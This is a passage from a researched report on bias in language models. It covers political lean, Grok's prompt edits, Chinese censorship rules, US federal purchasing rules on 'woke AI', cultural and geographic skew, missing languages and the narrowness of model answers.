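| Llama 4 | 66 |

Anthropic wrote the test and used Claude as the main grader, which could have helped its own models, although two competitors scored higher. Differences of one or two points mean little. Grok 4's high score is more informative, because Grok was the outlier in Sweden and chose Republicans in the midterm test. Those studies used later or unspecified versions, so Grok may have changed. The paired prompts could also have missed a bias, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one when a user asks an open question.

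The models in both reports are about a year old, and developers have replaced them several times since. The midterm test provides more recent evidence on GPT and Grok, but it measures something much narrower than either company's test.

### Changes to Grok

The owner of a model can deliberately change its politics by training it on partisan text. A much quicker way is to edit the system prompt, the instructions that the owner adds to every conversation.

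Edits to the system prompt have visibly changed the opinions expressed by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and began to publish its prompts. In July, it added an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler on X, and xAI removed the instruction and apologised.

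For *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image*, The New York Times (2025) put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, and about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. In one case, Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation changed from misinformation to low birth rates the day after Musk called the first answer idiotic and promised to fix it.

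One person could therefore change overnight what a widely used chatbot told everyone about a contested question. The changes were clumsy, since many answers moved in what Musk would consider the wrong direction. Grok's search results may also have slanted its answers in the midterm test. Bot Mutiny reports that a Christian conservative voter guide turned up in 39% of those answers and posts from X in 41%.

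### What Chinese models decline to discuss

China regulates the viewpoints of chatbots directly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard tests this with two lists of questions. Developers must keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep at least 500 questions that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. The second list is there because a model that avoided all mention of Chinese politics would be useless to both the government and its users.

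In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they tended to give shorter and less accurate replies.

Censored training text could explain some of this, since state media have heavily influenced the text on the Chinese web, but deliberate training is the more likely cause of the refusals. A model that had only learned the official account would repeat it rather than refuse to answer. The Chinese models also refused more often than the American ones when the questions were in English, a language with plenty of uncensored text about China.

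If a developer publishes its model, others can undo some of the censorship. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Users of DeepSeek's own app cannot switch to that version. When the model refuses a question, they can tell that something is missing, but they may not notice when a fluent answer leaves out the same facts.

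### The US order on "woke AI"

The United States has no comparable rules for chatbots that the public uses, but it has tried to influence models through government purchasing. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", a model must give accurate answers to factual questions and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A developer can meet the second principle partly through disclosure, for example by publishing its system prompt.

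The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as a dogma to avoid. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, described DEI as the order's main target. A neutrality rule that singles out one side's ideas is not neutral, although the two principles would also cover a model that a developer had secretly biased towards the right.

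The White House budget office turned the order into instructions in December 2025. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), its director, Russell Vought, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report biased answers. Agencies may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as tests using pairs of political prompts. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) objected in Lawfare that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to check existing contracts.

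The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then spent most of 2026 on a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft called for contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles and barred a system from refusing requests because of its developer's own discretionary policies. The June draft dropped that bar and the mention of DEI, but required contractors to "ensure" that their models complied. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to parts of the June draft.

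The final text is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, and so has the ban on embedding partisan judgements. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective on factual questions. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias. The government keeps the right to test models itself for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time.

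The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and that the agency plans to add it to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November. A formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come. The order and the budget office's memo remain in force, so agencies still have to apply the two principles in their contracts. Nobody has yet had to define "unsolicited ideological content" in a dispute, and the clause's effect on models' output depends heavily on that definition.

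### Three political complaints

Conservatives complain that models lean left and that their developers made them so. The order gives examples, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The first claim has good support, since OpinionQA, IssueBench and the American readers all found a left lean using quite different methods. The main exceptions are Grok and the Swedish texts. The lean is also weaker in ordinary writing than forced-choice questions suggest, and models do not lean left on every issue.

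There is less evidence that developers intended the liberal slant. In 2023 it appeared in OpenAI's tuned models but not in the untuned ones, which suggests that tuning introduced it. But Santurkar and colleagues noted that the groups whose opinions the tuned models matched resembled the people OpenAI had hired to rate answers, who were mostly young and college-educated. Recruiting raters without regard to their politics could therefore produce such a slant without anyone intending it. The image generator is a better example of intent, because its developer had evidently tried to make the pictures more diverse, though it probably didn't intend to produce historically inaccurate pictures of popes.

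Critics on the left say that models repeat the outlook of powerful groups, and that rich owners and governments can skew them further. Grok and the Chinese models support the second claim. The first is harder to reconcile with the opinion surveys, but it does not have to be about party politics. The dialect tests suggest that a model can agree with Democrats about racism and still mark down a Black job applicant's writing. Critics on the left also object specifically to the order, which lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. If a developer responded by training a model to avoid those terms, users would lose words that some of them need to describe their own experience, which is close to what Fricker means by hermeneutical injustice.

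Libertarians object to models that favour government intervention, and to governments that tell developers what a model may say. Political Compass results partly support the first objection. They usually place models on the economic left, but also on the libertarian side of social questions. The results also depend on the format, as the blog-post experiment showed.

Their second objection is stronger. China's rules show that a government can make companies train models to avoid whole subjects. The American clause is far weaker and applies only to what the government buys, but it lets officials test for factors they choose and suspend a product at will. A company that sells the same model to everyone might adjust it for all its users to keep a federal contract. No study has tested whether any developer has done so. Researchers could give the same writing tasks to versions of a model released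 before and after the clause took effect, though other changes between versions would make the cause hard to isolate.

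## Whose cultures, places and languages models know

A model's training text affects which countries' values it expresses, which places it mentions and which distinctions it can make in a language. Researchers have studied values the most, because they can compare a model's answers with people's answers to international surveys.

### National values

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) put the survey's questions to OpenAI's GPT, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations.

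GPT's answers were most like those of people in the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Australia and Germany. They were least like those of people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the more distant a nation was, the less GPT's answers resembled its people's (r = −0.70). Atari and colleagues sum up the pattern as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", using psychologists' acronym for societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic.

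How closely people's answers resemble GPT's may depend more on their country's wealth than on whether it is Western. Resemblance to GPT correlated more strongly with income per person (0.85) than with cultural distance. GPT was also an outlier on two of the main dimensions along which nations differ, so although its answers were closest to Americans', they still differed from them.

Atari and colleagues found a similar pattern in how GPT groups things. Asked which two of "shampoo", "hair" and "beard" go together, some people choose hair and beard because they belong to the same category, and others choose hair and shampoo because people use them together. People in WEIRD societies tend to choose by category. GPT's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When the researchers asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am…", GPT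 tended to give personal characteristics, whereas people in less WEIRD societies more often mention family and social roles. GPT's description of an average person therefore fits a minority of people.

The study tested one company's models, which are now old. *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) nevertheless presents the study's results as evidence about "modern AI systems".

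Newer tests also suggest that models lean towards Western values. Many use a map that places countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (an emphasis on economic security and safety) to "self-expression" (an emphasis on personal freedom). Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia. Two models refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half. That half contains most rich Western countries but also some in Latin America, so it is only a rough sign of Western values. The models' scores also differed widely, with GPT-4o mini at 6.05 on self-expression and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28. Changing the prompt's tone could move a model by as much as 2.4 units.

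Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes an investigation by The Economist, which gave the survey to 25 leading models. Most of them also fell in the self-expression half, and were again far apart from one another.

A developer's nationality seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), researchers gave the survey and a questionnaire on moral judgements to ten Chinese and ten American models, and found that American values persisted in the Chinese models. Chinese developers have trained their models to refuse questions about Chinese politics, but that training probably has little effect on answers about family or trust. The Chinese models may also have learned from much of the same English text as the American ones.

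### What models know about other people's values

A model can know about values that it doesn't express by default. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly three models represent different countries internally with how similarly people in 43 of those countries answered the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model and the layers used. The models' representations therefore matched cultural similarity at least as well as geographic distance alone, which gave a correlation of 0.25.

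In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), researchers had models answer the survey for particular countries at particular dates. The models were accurate about how countries differ but unreliable about how each country's values had changed. This resembles the value-lock that Bender and colleagues warned about, since a model could describe a country's values from decades ago to someone asking about the present.

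PsyPost reports on a study that compared models' estimates of national moral values with the answers of 90,802 people. The researchers suspected that models would overestimate moral concern in Western societies and underestimate it elsewhere. According to PsyPost, a model that lacks information about a culture tends to rely on patterns from the text that dominates its training data, much as people stereotype groups they have rarely met.

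The comparison also depends on which survey questions researchers choose. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to score ten countries on a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Japan scores 4.07, above the United States at 3.52 and Germany at 3.38. Psychologists have usually described Japan as the more collectivist society, so a model that looked too individualist for Japanese users on one set of questions could look too collectivist on another.

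It is also unclear how closely a model should match each country. The survey asks whether homosexuality can ever be justified, and in some countries most people say it never can. A model that adopted the local average would give a gay teenager there the same answer. A model that accurately reports what people in a country believe is easier to defend than one that agrees with them. *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, by Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, addresses this problem by checking models' survey answers against human rights principles as well as the values of WEIRD countries.

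### Geographical erasure

Some countries rarely appear in models' output. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) measured this by giving models the start of a sentence, such as "I live in", and recording the probability that each country's name came next. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers, because the models were trained mainly on English text.

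A country counts as erased if

real share / predicted share > r,

where r is a threshold that the researchers set at 3. Suppose that a country has 12% of the English speakers in the comparison and the model gives it 2% of the probability. The ratio is 6, so the country is erased. If the model gave it 5%, the ratio would be 2.4 and the country would not count as erased, although the model would still be underpredicting it by more than half.

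To measure how much erasure there is overall, Schwöbel and colleagues add up

real share × log(real share / predicted share)

for all the erased countries. With natural logarithms, the country in the example adds 0.12 × 1.79, or about 0.21. A country with 0.1% of the speakers and 0.01% of the probability has a worse ratio, 10, but adds only 0.002. The score therefore gives most weight to erasure that affects many people.

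The researchers tested ten models, including versions of GPT-2 and an open reproduction of Llama, with 955 wordings of the prompt. Of 127 countries, 22 were erased by at least one model, and all ten models erased Nigeria, Pakistan, Uganda, Madagascar and Eswatini. GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

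The training text seems to explain most of this. GPT-NeoX's erasure score was 0.46 against English-speaking populations but only 0.08 against how often each country appeared in its training corpus. The corpus itself also scored 0.46 against the populations. The model reproduced the proportions of its training text fairly closely, as expected from next-word training. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

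The reference counts of English speakers are open to question, however, because they are often self-reported and include second-language speakers, some of whom may seldom write in English. Counting only native speakers would probably make Nigeria's and Pakistan's shares much smaller. The researchers had no counts for many central African countries, so they could not test whether models erase them.

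The test also measures how readily a model names a country, which is different from how much it knows about that country. A model might almost never complete "I live in" with "Uganda" and still answer questions about Uganda well. This low probability matters more when a user leaves the choice of country to the model, for example by asking for a story about a family or a sample address for a form. A low sampling temperature would make Uganda even rarer.

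*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) identifies a gap in how Schwöbel and colleagues argue from numbers to harm. They mention that scholars study erasure in the context of imperialism and colonialism, but they don't explain how that history bears on their measure. The ratio alone cannot distinguish a country that colonial powers silenced from one whose people mostly write in another language.

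Developers can reduce this kind of erasure. Schwöbel and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2 to lower its erasure score. The score fell sharply, even for prompts with pronouns not used in this training, though it fell less for prompts with new verbs. The model also became about 5% worse at predicting ordinary text. This training changes how often the model names Uganda without adding any information about the country.

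### Words that a translation loses

A system can write a language fluently and still miss distinctions that its speakers make every day. Helm and colleagues call this language modeling bias when it comes from the system's design. Speakers of the neglected languages then have to simplify what they say.

Words for relatives show how this happens. Hungarian has separate everyday words for an elder brother (*báty*) and a younger brother (*öcs*), and its general word for a brother is rare. Researchers gave a leading translation system the English sentence "My brother is three years younger than me", and its Hungarian translation meant "My elder brother is three years younger than me". The system made the same kind of mistake in Japanese, Korean and Mongolian. The Hungarian sentence was grammatically correct, so a user who did not know the language would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

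Current chatbots would probably translate that sentence correctly, because the wording makes clear who is younger. "My brother called" is harder because the English leaves out whether he is older or younger. A Hungarian speaker would normally include this, so even a human translator would have to guess or ask.

Some of the loss is avoidable because it comes from using English as a bridge. Systems often translate French into Italian by way of English. French and Italian both distinguish a female cousin from a male one, but English doesn't, so a French *cousine* can become a male cousin in Italian. Several multilingual dictionaries for computers have the same weakness because they link the words of every language to a list of about 100,000 English meanings. Swahili, for example, has separate words for raw and cooked rice, but these dictionaries link both to "rice".

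Adding more Swahili text would not repair a dictionary whose list of meanings is incomplete. It would help a language model more, because a model can learn from context that one Swahili word goes with markets and another with meals. Biased design is therefore harder to distinguish from a lack of data in language models than in dictionaries. People who know the language can supply a dictionary's missing meanings. Local experts, for example, have helped build a Scottish Gaelic lexicon of about 10,000 words, including many with no direct English translation.

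### How many languages are missing

Most languages have very little text for models to train on. Saurabh Khanna and Xinxu Li tried to measure this shortage in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*. They gave each of 7,613 living languages two scores. "Vitality" combines the number of native speakers with a rating of how well the language is passing to the next generation. "Digitality" combines the language's presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, an archive of language materials and a public library of datasets and models. They then sorted the languages into four groups.

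| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | high | high | 33 |
| Digital Echoes | low | high | 6 |
| Fading Voices | low | low | 36 |
| Invisible Giants | high | low | 27 |

About 2,000 languages are reportedly "Invisible Giants", with "millions of active speakers" but hardly any presence online. Javanese, for example, has more than 69 million speakers but little text on the sites that developers use, whereas Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large presence.

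Javanese has far more speakers than most languages in the group. If each of the 2,000 languages had just two million speakers, together they would account for four billion people, about half the world. A language needs only a high vitality score to count as a Giant, and one with a few thousand speakers could score high if children are still learning it. Elsewhere, Khanna and Li describe the languages as "collectively spoken by millions", which is a much weaker claim and certainly true.

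The figures have other problems. The four shares add up to 102%, slightly more than rounding can explain. Khanna and Li write that they divided "high" from "low" at the median, which should give half of the languages high vitality, but the shares in the table add up to 60%. The dividing lines in their charts are at zero, so they may have used the average instead. A different line would move many languages into or out of the Giants.

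The low digital scores may also be partly due to the tools used. Khanna and Li identified the language of web pages with two programs, fastText and CLD3, whose standard versions each recognise fewer than 200 languages. A page in any other language would be counted under the wrong language or not counted at all. Private messages are also missing, although developers would not normally train on those.

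Khanna and Li cite a narrower count that is easier to interpret. Simons and colleagues checked 143 digital platforms in 2022 and found full support for only 33 languages. This supports the conclusion that technology serves very few languages well, but it doesn't show how many widely spoken languages are left out.

### Oral and Indigenous knowledge

Many languages that are scarce online have strong oral traditions, and their speakers have never written down much of what they know, including much Indigenous knowledge about medicine, land and history. A model cannot learn this knowledge from the web, and what it does learn may come from outsiders. Khanna and Li point out that commercial language technology still relies heavily on translations and grammars that missionaries produced in the colonial era.

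One argument for including this knowledge is practical. A farmer who speaks only an unsupported language can't ask a model about a crop disease, and other farmers can't learn what that community knows about the same crop from a model trained only on published agricultural science. Khanna and Li argue that when models work badly in a language, its speakers use it less online, which leaves even less text for training the next model.

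Communities that want control over their data object to how developers usually obtain it. Institutions in richer countries collect the data, build products with it and sell those products back to the people it came from. For example, a company could profit from a plant remedy without paying or even naming the people who discovered it. The data sovereignty movement holds that communities should decide who may collect their data and for what purpose.

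Many Aboriginal communities in Australia restrict certain stories and ceremonies to people who have been initiated. A public chatbot answers anyone, without an elder to judge who is asking and whether they are ready to hear the answer. Communities also can't easily withdraw consent after a model has been trained on a recording, because removing what the model learned is much harder than deleting the recording from a dataset.

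The two positions are partly compatible. A community may want keyboards, spell-checkers and speech recognition in its language while keeping its ceremonies out of any dataset. Khanna and Li recommend data trusts, in which speakers decide how others collect, use and make money from their data. A trust would still need a fair way to decide who represents the community, since its members may disagree. It would also have little control over recordings and books that anthropologists published long ago.

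Deliberate secrecy also complicates measurement. Khanna and Li subtract a language's vitality from its digitality and treat a large shortfall as a need for action. The formula gives the same result whether speakers want more of their language online but lack the means, or have chosen to keep it offline, and researchers can learn which is true only from the speakers.

### Writing suggestions in India and the United States

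A model's default culture can also influence what people write themselves. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed and could accept one by pressing tab.

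GPT-4o's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. Indian and American participants both wrote faster with the suggestions. The Indian participants relied on them more, taking 53% of their text from GPT-4o, compared with 42% for the Americans.

With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays, measured by comparing embeddings, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Some increase was likely in any case, because both groups were accepting text from the same model. Essays within each country also became more alike. To see which group had moved more toward the other, Agarwal and colleagues compared essays by people who had used the suggestions with essays by people from the other country who hadn't. Indians moved toward the Americans' unaided style (d = 0.22) more than Americans moved toward the Indians' (d = 0.12).

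Both effects are small, and the difference between them may be partly because the Indian participants accepted more text. The significance tests also overstate how certain the results are, because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote the essays.

The emails are better evidence of a change in style, because the writers were not asked about anything Indian or American. Without suggestions, a classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 82.9% of emails. With suggestions, its accuracy fell to 60%, while guessing "Indian" every time would have been right 55% of the time. Corrected grammar does not seem to explain the change in the Indians' writing, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce their errors.

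Some detail also disappeared when participants had suggestions. One participant writing about Diwali without them described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Another, with suggestions, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any holiday. It is less clear whether the suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none without them did, but the share who chose Christmas barely changed (13.9% against 12.5%).

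GPT-4o had the knowledge to make better suggestions. In a preliminary test, it switched to Indian ones once the text before the cursor mentioned something Indian. A chatbot user can supply that context in a sentence, but people using autocomplete in an email program usually can't give the model instructions. The company that runs the program could tell the model where the user lives, but the model might then suggest biryani several times to an Indian who wants to write about pizza.

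## How narrow the answers to open questions are

GPT-4o gave everyone the same suggestions, pizza and Christmas, though neither was a mistake. Answers to factual questions can also be correct but narrow. The Decoder reports an example from Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) in which someone asks what causes inflation and a model answers "monetary policy". Monetary policy does affect prices, so the answer is not a hallucination, but a user who reads nothing else won't learn that an oil shortage can raise prices too.

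Mathematical proofs are a clearer case, because nobody disputes that they are valid. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by taking any finite list of primes, multiplying them together and adding one. No prime on the list divides the result exactly, so the list must be missing at least one prime. The theorem has at least 200 known proofs, but when Kirsten and colleagues asked models ten times for a proof, the models kept giving Euclid's. A student who receives it has a correct answer but doesn't see the techniques used in other proofs.

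Epistemic diversity is the range of distinct valid claims, answers or explanations that a model makes available. A model can do well on every accuracy test and still have little epistemic diversity.

### Why philosophers value a spread of approaches

Researchers rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. The philosopher Helen Longino argued in 1990 that a scientific community can correct biases that no member could correct alone, provided its members hold each other to account. Kirsten and colleagues draw on this argument and on Kevin Zollman's 2010 warning that a community can settle on the worse of two theories if it agrees too early.

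The history of stomach ulcers shows how this can happen. In 1954 a gastroenterologist examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The stain he used does not show the relevant bacterium well. For about 30 years doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing stomach acid, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium was the main cause. Nearly everyone had believed a careful study, so nobody had to behave unreasonably for the mistake to last.

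Zollman simulated groups of scientists choosing between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist used whichever method looked better so far and learned from the results. Groups whose members saw everyone's results chose the better method less often than groups whose members saw only a few colleagues' results, because a run of bad luck could lead the whole group to abandon the better method at once. Stubborn scientists also protected a group from this, but groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree at all, so diversity helped only for a time. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* likewise warns that anything that prolongs disagreement can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

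A popular language model resembles Zollman's well-connected group of scientists in that it can give the same account to millions of people at once. The comparison is loose, though, because Zollman's scientists ran experiments and most chatbot users don't.

### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted how many different claims models make about a topic. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from democracy and nuclear weapons to Diego Maradona and the Tigray War, using 200 prompt templates such as "write me an essay about". Another model then split the 1.7 million responses into about 70 million individual claims.

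A program then grouped claims that mean the same thing, putting two together if each entailed the other. Comparing embeddings would have been simpler but less reliable. For example, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory and the claim that he isn't have embeddings with a similarity of 0.94.

To score the groups, Wright and colleagues used Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places:

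D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy, which is higher when the claims are spread more evenly.

Suppose that 90% of a model's answers give one explanation and 10% give another. The entropy is −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.33, so the score is e^0.33, or about 1.4. The answers are as varied as if the model had 1.4 equally common explanations. Ten explanations with 10% each would score exactly 10. If one of them made up 91% of answers and the other nine 1% each, the score would fall to about 1.6, although a simple count would still be 10.

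A larger sample turns up more rare claims, so a fair comparison needs samples that are equally complete. Ecologists estimate completeness from the number of species they have seen only once, and the same method works for claims. If 100 of the 1,000 claims in a sample appear only once, roughly 10% of the model's further claims will probably be new, so the sample is about 90% complete. Before comparing models, Wright and colleagues reduced each sample to the completeness of the least complete one.

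### Newer models, larger models and web search

Newer models made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved the most, and GPT-5 had the highest variety score, 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, about 19% higher than GPT-5. The search sample was less complete than the models' samples, so the real gap is probably larger.

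Wright and colleagues conclude that people as a whole would find more varied information by reading the top web pages than by asking a model in different ways. This assumes that they read well down the list, but few people open the fortieth result. Someone who reads only the first page or two might come across fewer claims than a long answer from GPT-5 contains.

Retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, closed part of the gap. Models averaged about 940 when they answered from memory and about 1,600 when they were given passages from web pages.

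Larger models made less varied claims. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 points lower than medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same claims. Small models may also have scored higher because they tend to make more factual errors. The index does not check whether a claim is true, so each error can count as another distinct claim.

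Retrieval helped most on topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The gain was generally larger where the search results were more varied (r = 0.73). The researchers ran their searches from the United States, which may have left out pages from other countries.

For eight countries, Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The models reflected significantly more of the English articles for five countries, and significantly more of the local-language articles for none. Longer English articles could explain part of the gap, because they give a model's claims more to match. The prompts were also in English. Chatbots' answers about governments can change with the language of the question, so asking in the local language might bring out more local knowledge.

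### How much of a list models cover

Wright and colleagues' index needs no list of correct answers, so it can't show what a model has left out. Kirsten and colleagues start from such a list. They call the set of valid answers A and the set of answers a model gives A′, and measure coverage as the portion of A that also appears in A′. Coverage is narrow if

|A ∩ A′| < τ,

where the left side is the number of valid answers the model gave and τ is the smallest acceptable number. They don't fix a value for τ, because a class of students needs more variety than someone who wants one quick example.

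Researchers asked ten models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, to name or write about well-known people in six professions. In ten answers to the same prompt, the models gave between 1.9 and 4 different valid names on average. All 100 of Llama 4's short articles on a physicist were about Stephen Hawking.

Altogether, the models produced 6,000 answers for each profession. The table compares the names in them with Wikipedia's lists.

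| Profession | People on the list | Different names from all models | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women philosophers | 316 | 77 | 24 |
| Chemists | 670 | 153 | 23 |
| Computer scientists | 708 | 125 | 18 |
| Physicists | 1,077 | 70 | 6 |
| Poets | 2,499 | 147 | 6 |
| Composers | 4,983 | 121 | 2 |

The percentages depend heavily on the length of the list. The models named more composers than women philosophers, yet the share of listed composers they named was about a tenth as high. All the prompts asked for someone well known, and a list of nearly 5,000 composers must include many who aren't. But obscurity doesn't explain every omission, because no model ever named the film composers Hans Zimmer or John Williams. The number of people named is more informative than the percentage, and 6,000 answers about physicists included only 70 people.

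Kirsten and colleagues argue that their figures are an upper limit because Wikipedia's lists leave out some valid answers. Their argument is probably right here, but it would fail if models often named valid people missing from those lists.

### What a model shows and what it can produce

Kirsten and colleagues distinguish accessible diversity, the variety people get from ordinary prompts, from latent diversity, the variety a determined questioner can extract. They measured latent diversity by repeating a prompt in new conversations, each time giving the model a list of the people it had already named and asking it to avoid them.

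After 100 rounds, Gemini 3 had produced an average of 88 valid names per prompt, but in 100 ordinary answers it often gave only about 3% as many. It was the narrowest model by default but the broadest when pressed for more names, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its narrow answers. This fits the earlier finding that tuned models keep much of the variety they seem to have lost.

Weaker models ran out of valid names. Qwen 2.5 gave only 26 valid names per prompt, and 71% of the different names it gave were invalid, including Aristotle as a woman philosopher.

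### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using several models may not give people a much wider range of answers, because different models tend to converge on similar ideas. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses to each from 25 models. The average similarity between two models' responses, measured by comparing embeddings, was between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most responses compared it to a river.

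Two models' answers can have an average similarity of 0.71 without sharing ideas, because answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using responses from the earlier study. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72 for pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

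Some convergence remains after allowing for this. Jiang and colleagues report that 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, only 20 to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored that high.

Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of the responses used the metaphor of a river. By the index that Wright and colleagues used, the responses contained the equivalent of 6.2 equally common metaphors. That figure includes responses that listed several metaphors, and it fell to 1.9 among those that used only one. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it makes models look more uniform than most topics would.

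It is unclear whether people would give more varied answers. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, so a model trained on human writing might be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect answers from people online, but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

Models also differ in ways that an average similarity may not show. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for a proof of Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about remainders, the Gemini models used induction, while the GPT models tended to use Euler's theorem.

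The choice of measure also affects whether models seem to be improving. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of claims in model responses had risen over time, but when they scored the same responses by embedding similarity, as Jiang and colleagues had, they found little change in most models.

### What asking for alternatives achieves

A user can get much more variety by asking for it. When Kirsten and colleagues followed a model's answer with "Can you suggest a different person?" nine times, they got 8.2 different valid names on average, compared with 2.9 from ten separate ordinary prompts. Asking for ten responses at once also helped, though less. Models still favoured the most famous people and left out much of each list of valid names.

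Raising the temperature did little to vary the answers. Gemini 3's piece on a chemist had a livelier title at temperature 1.5 than at 1.0, but both versions were about Antoine Lavoisier.

Rewording a request has a more mixed effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts for metaphors, one of which told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The rewordings also roughly doubled the share of responses the labelling model couldn't classify, so the text became more varied without clearly containing more ideas.

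Asking a model for alternatives helps only users who suspect that there are some. A student who doesn't know that a theorem has a second proof has no reason to ask for one. Companies could help, for example by instructing a model to mention other approaches when a question has several good answers. That would be cheaper than retraining the model, and it would help users who don't know to ask.

### When a standard answer is best

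A patient who asks what causes stomach ulcers needs the accepted answer, not a survey of abandoned theories. Peterson gives the example of a doctor who asks for possible infections and expects the most common ones first. A model that was equally likely to name any disease would give more diverse but much less useful answers. Kirsten and colleagues agree that developers should not always maximise diversity.

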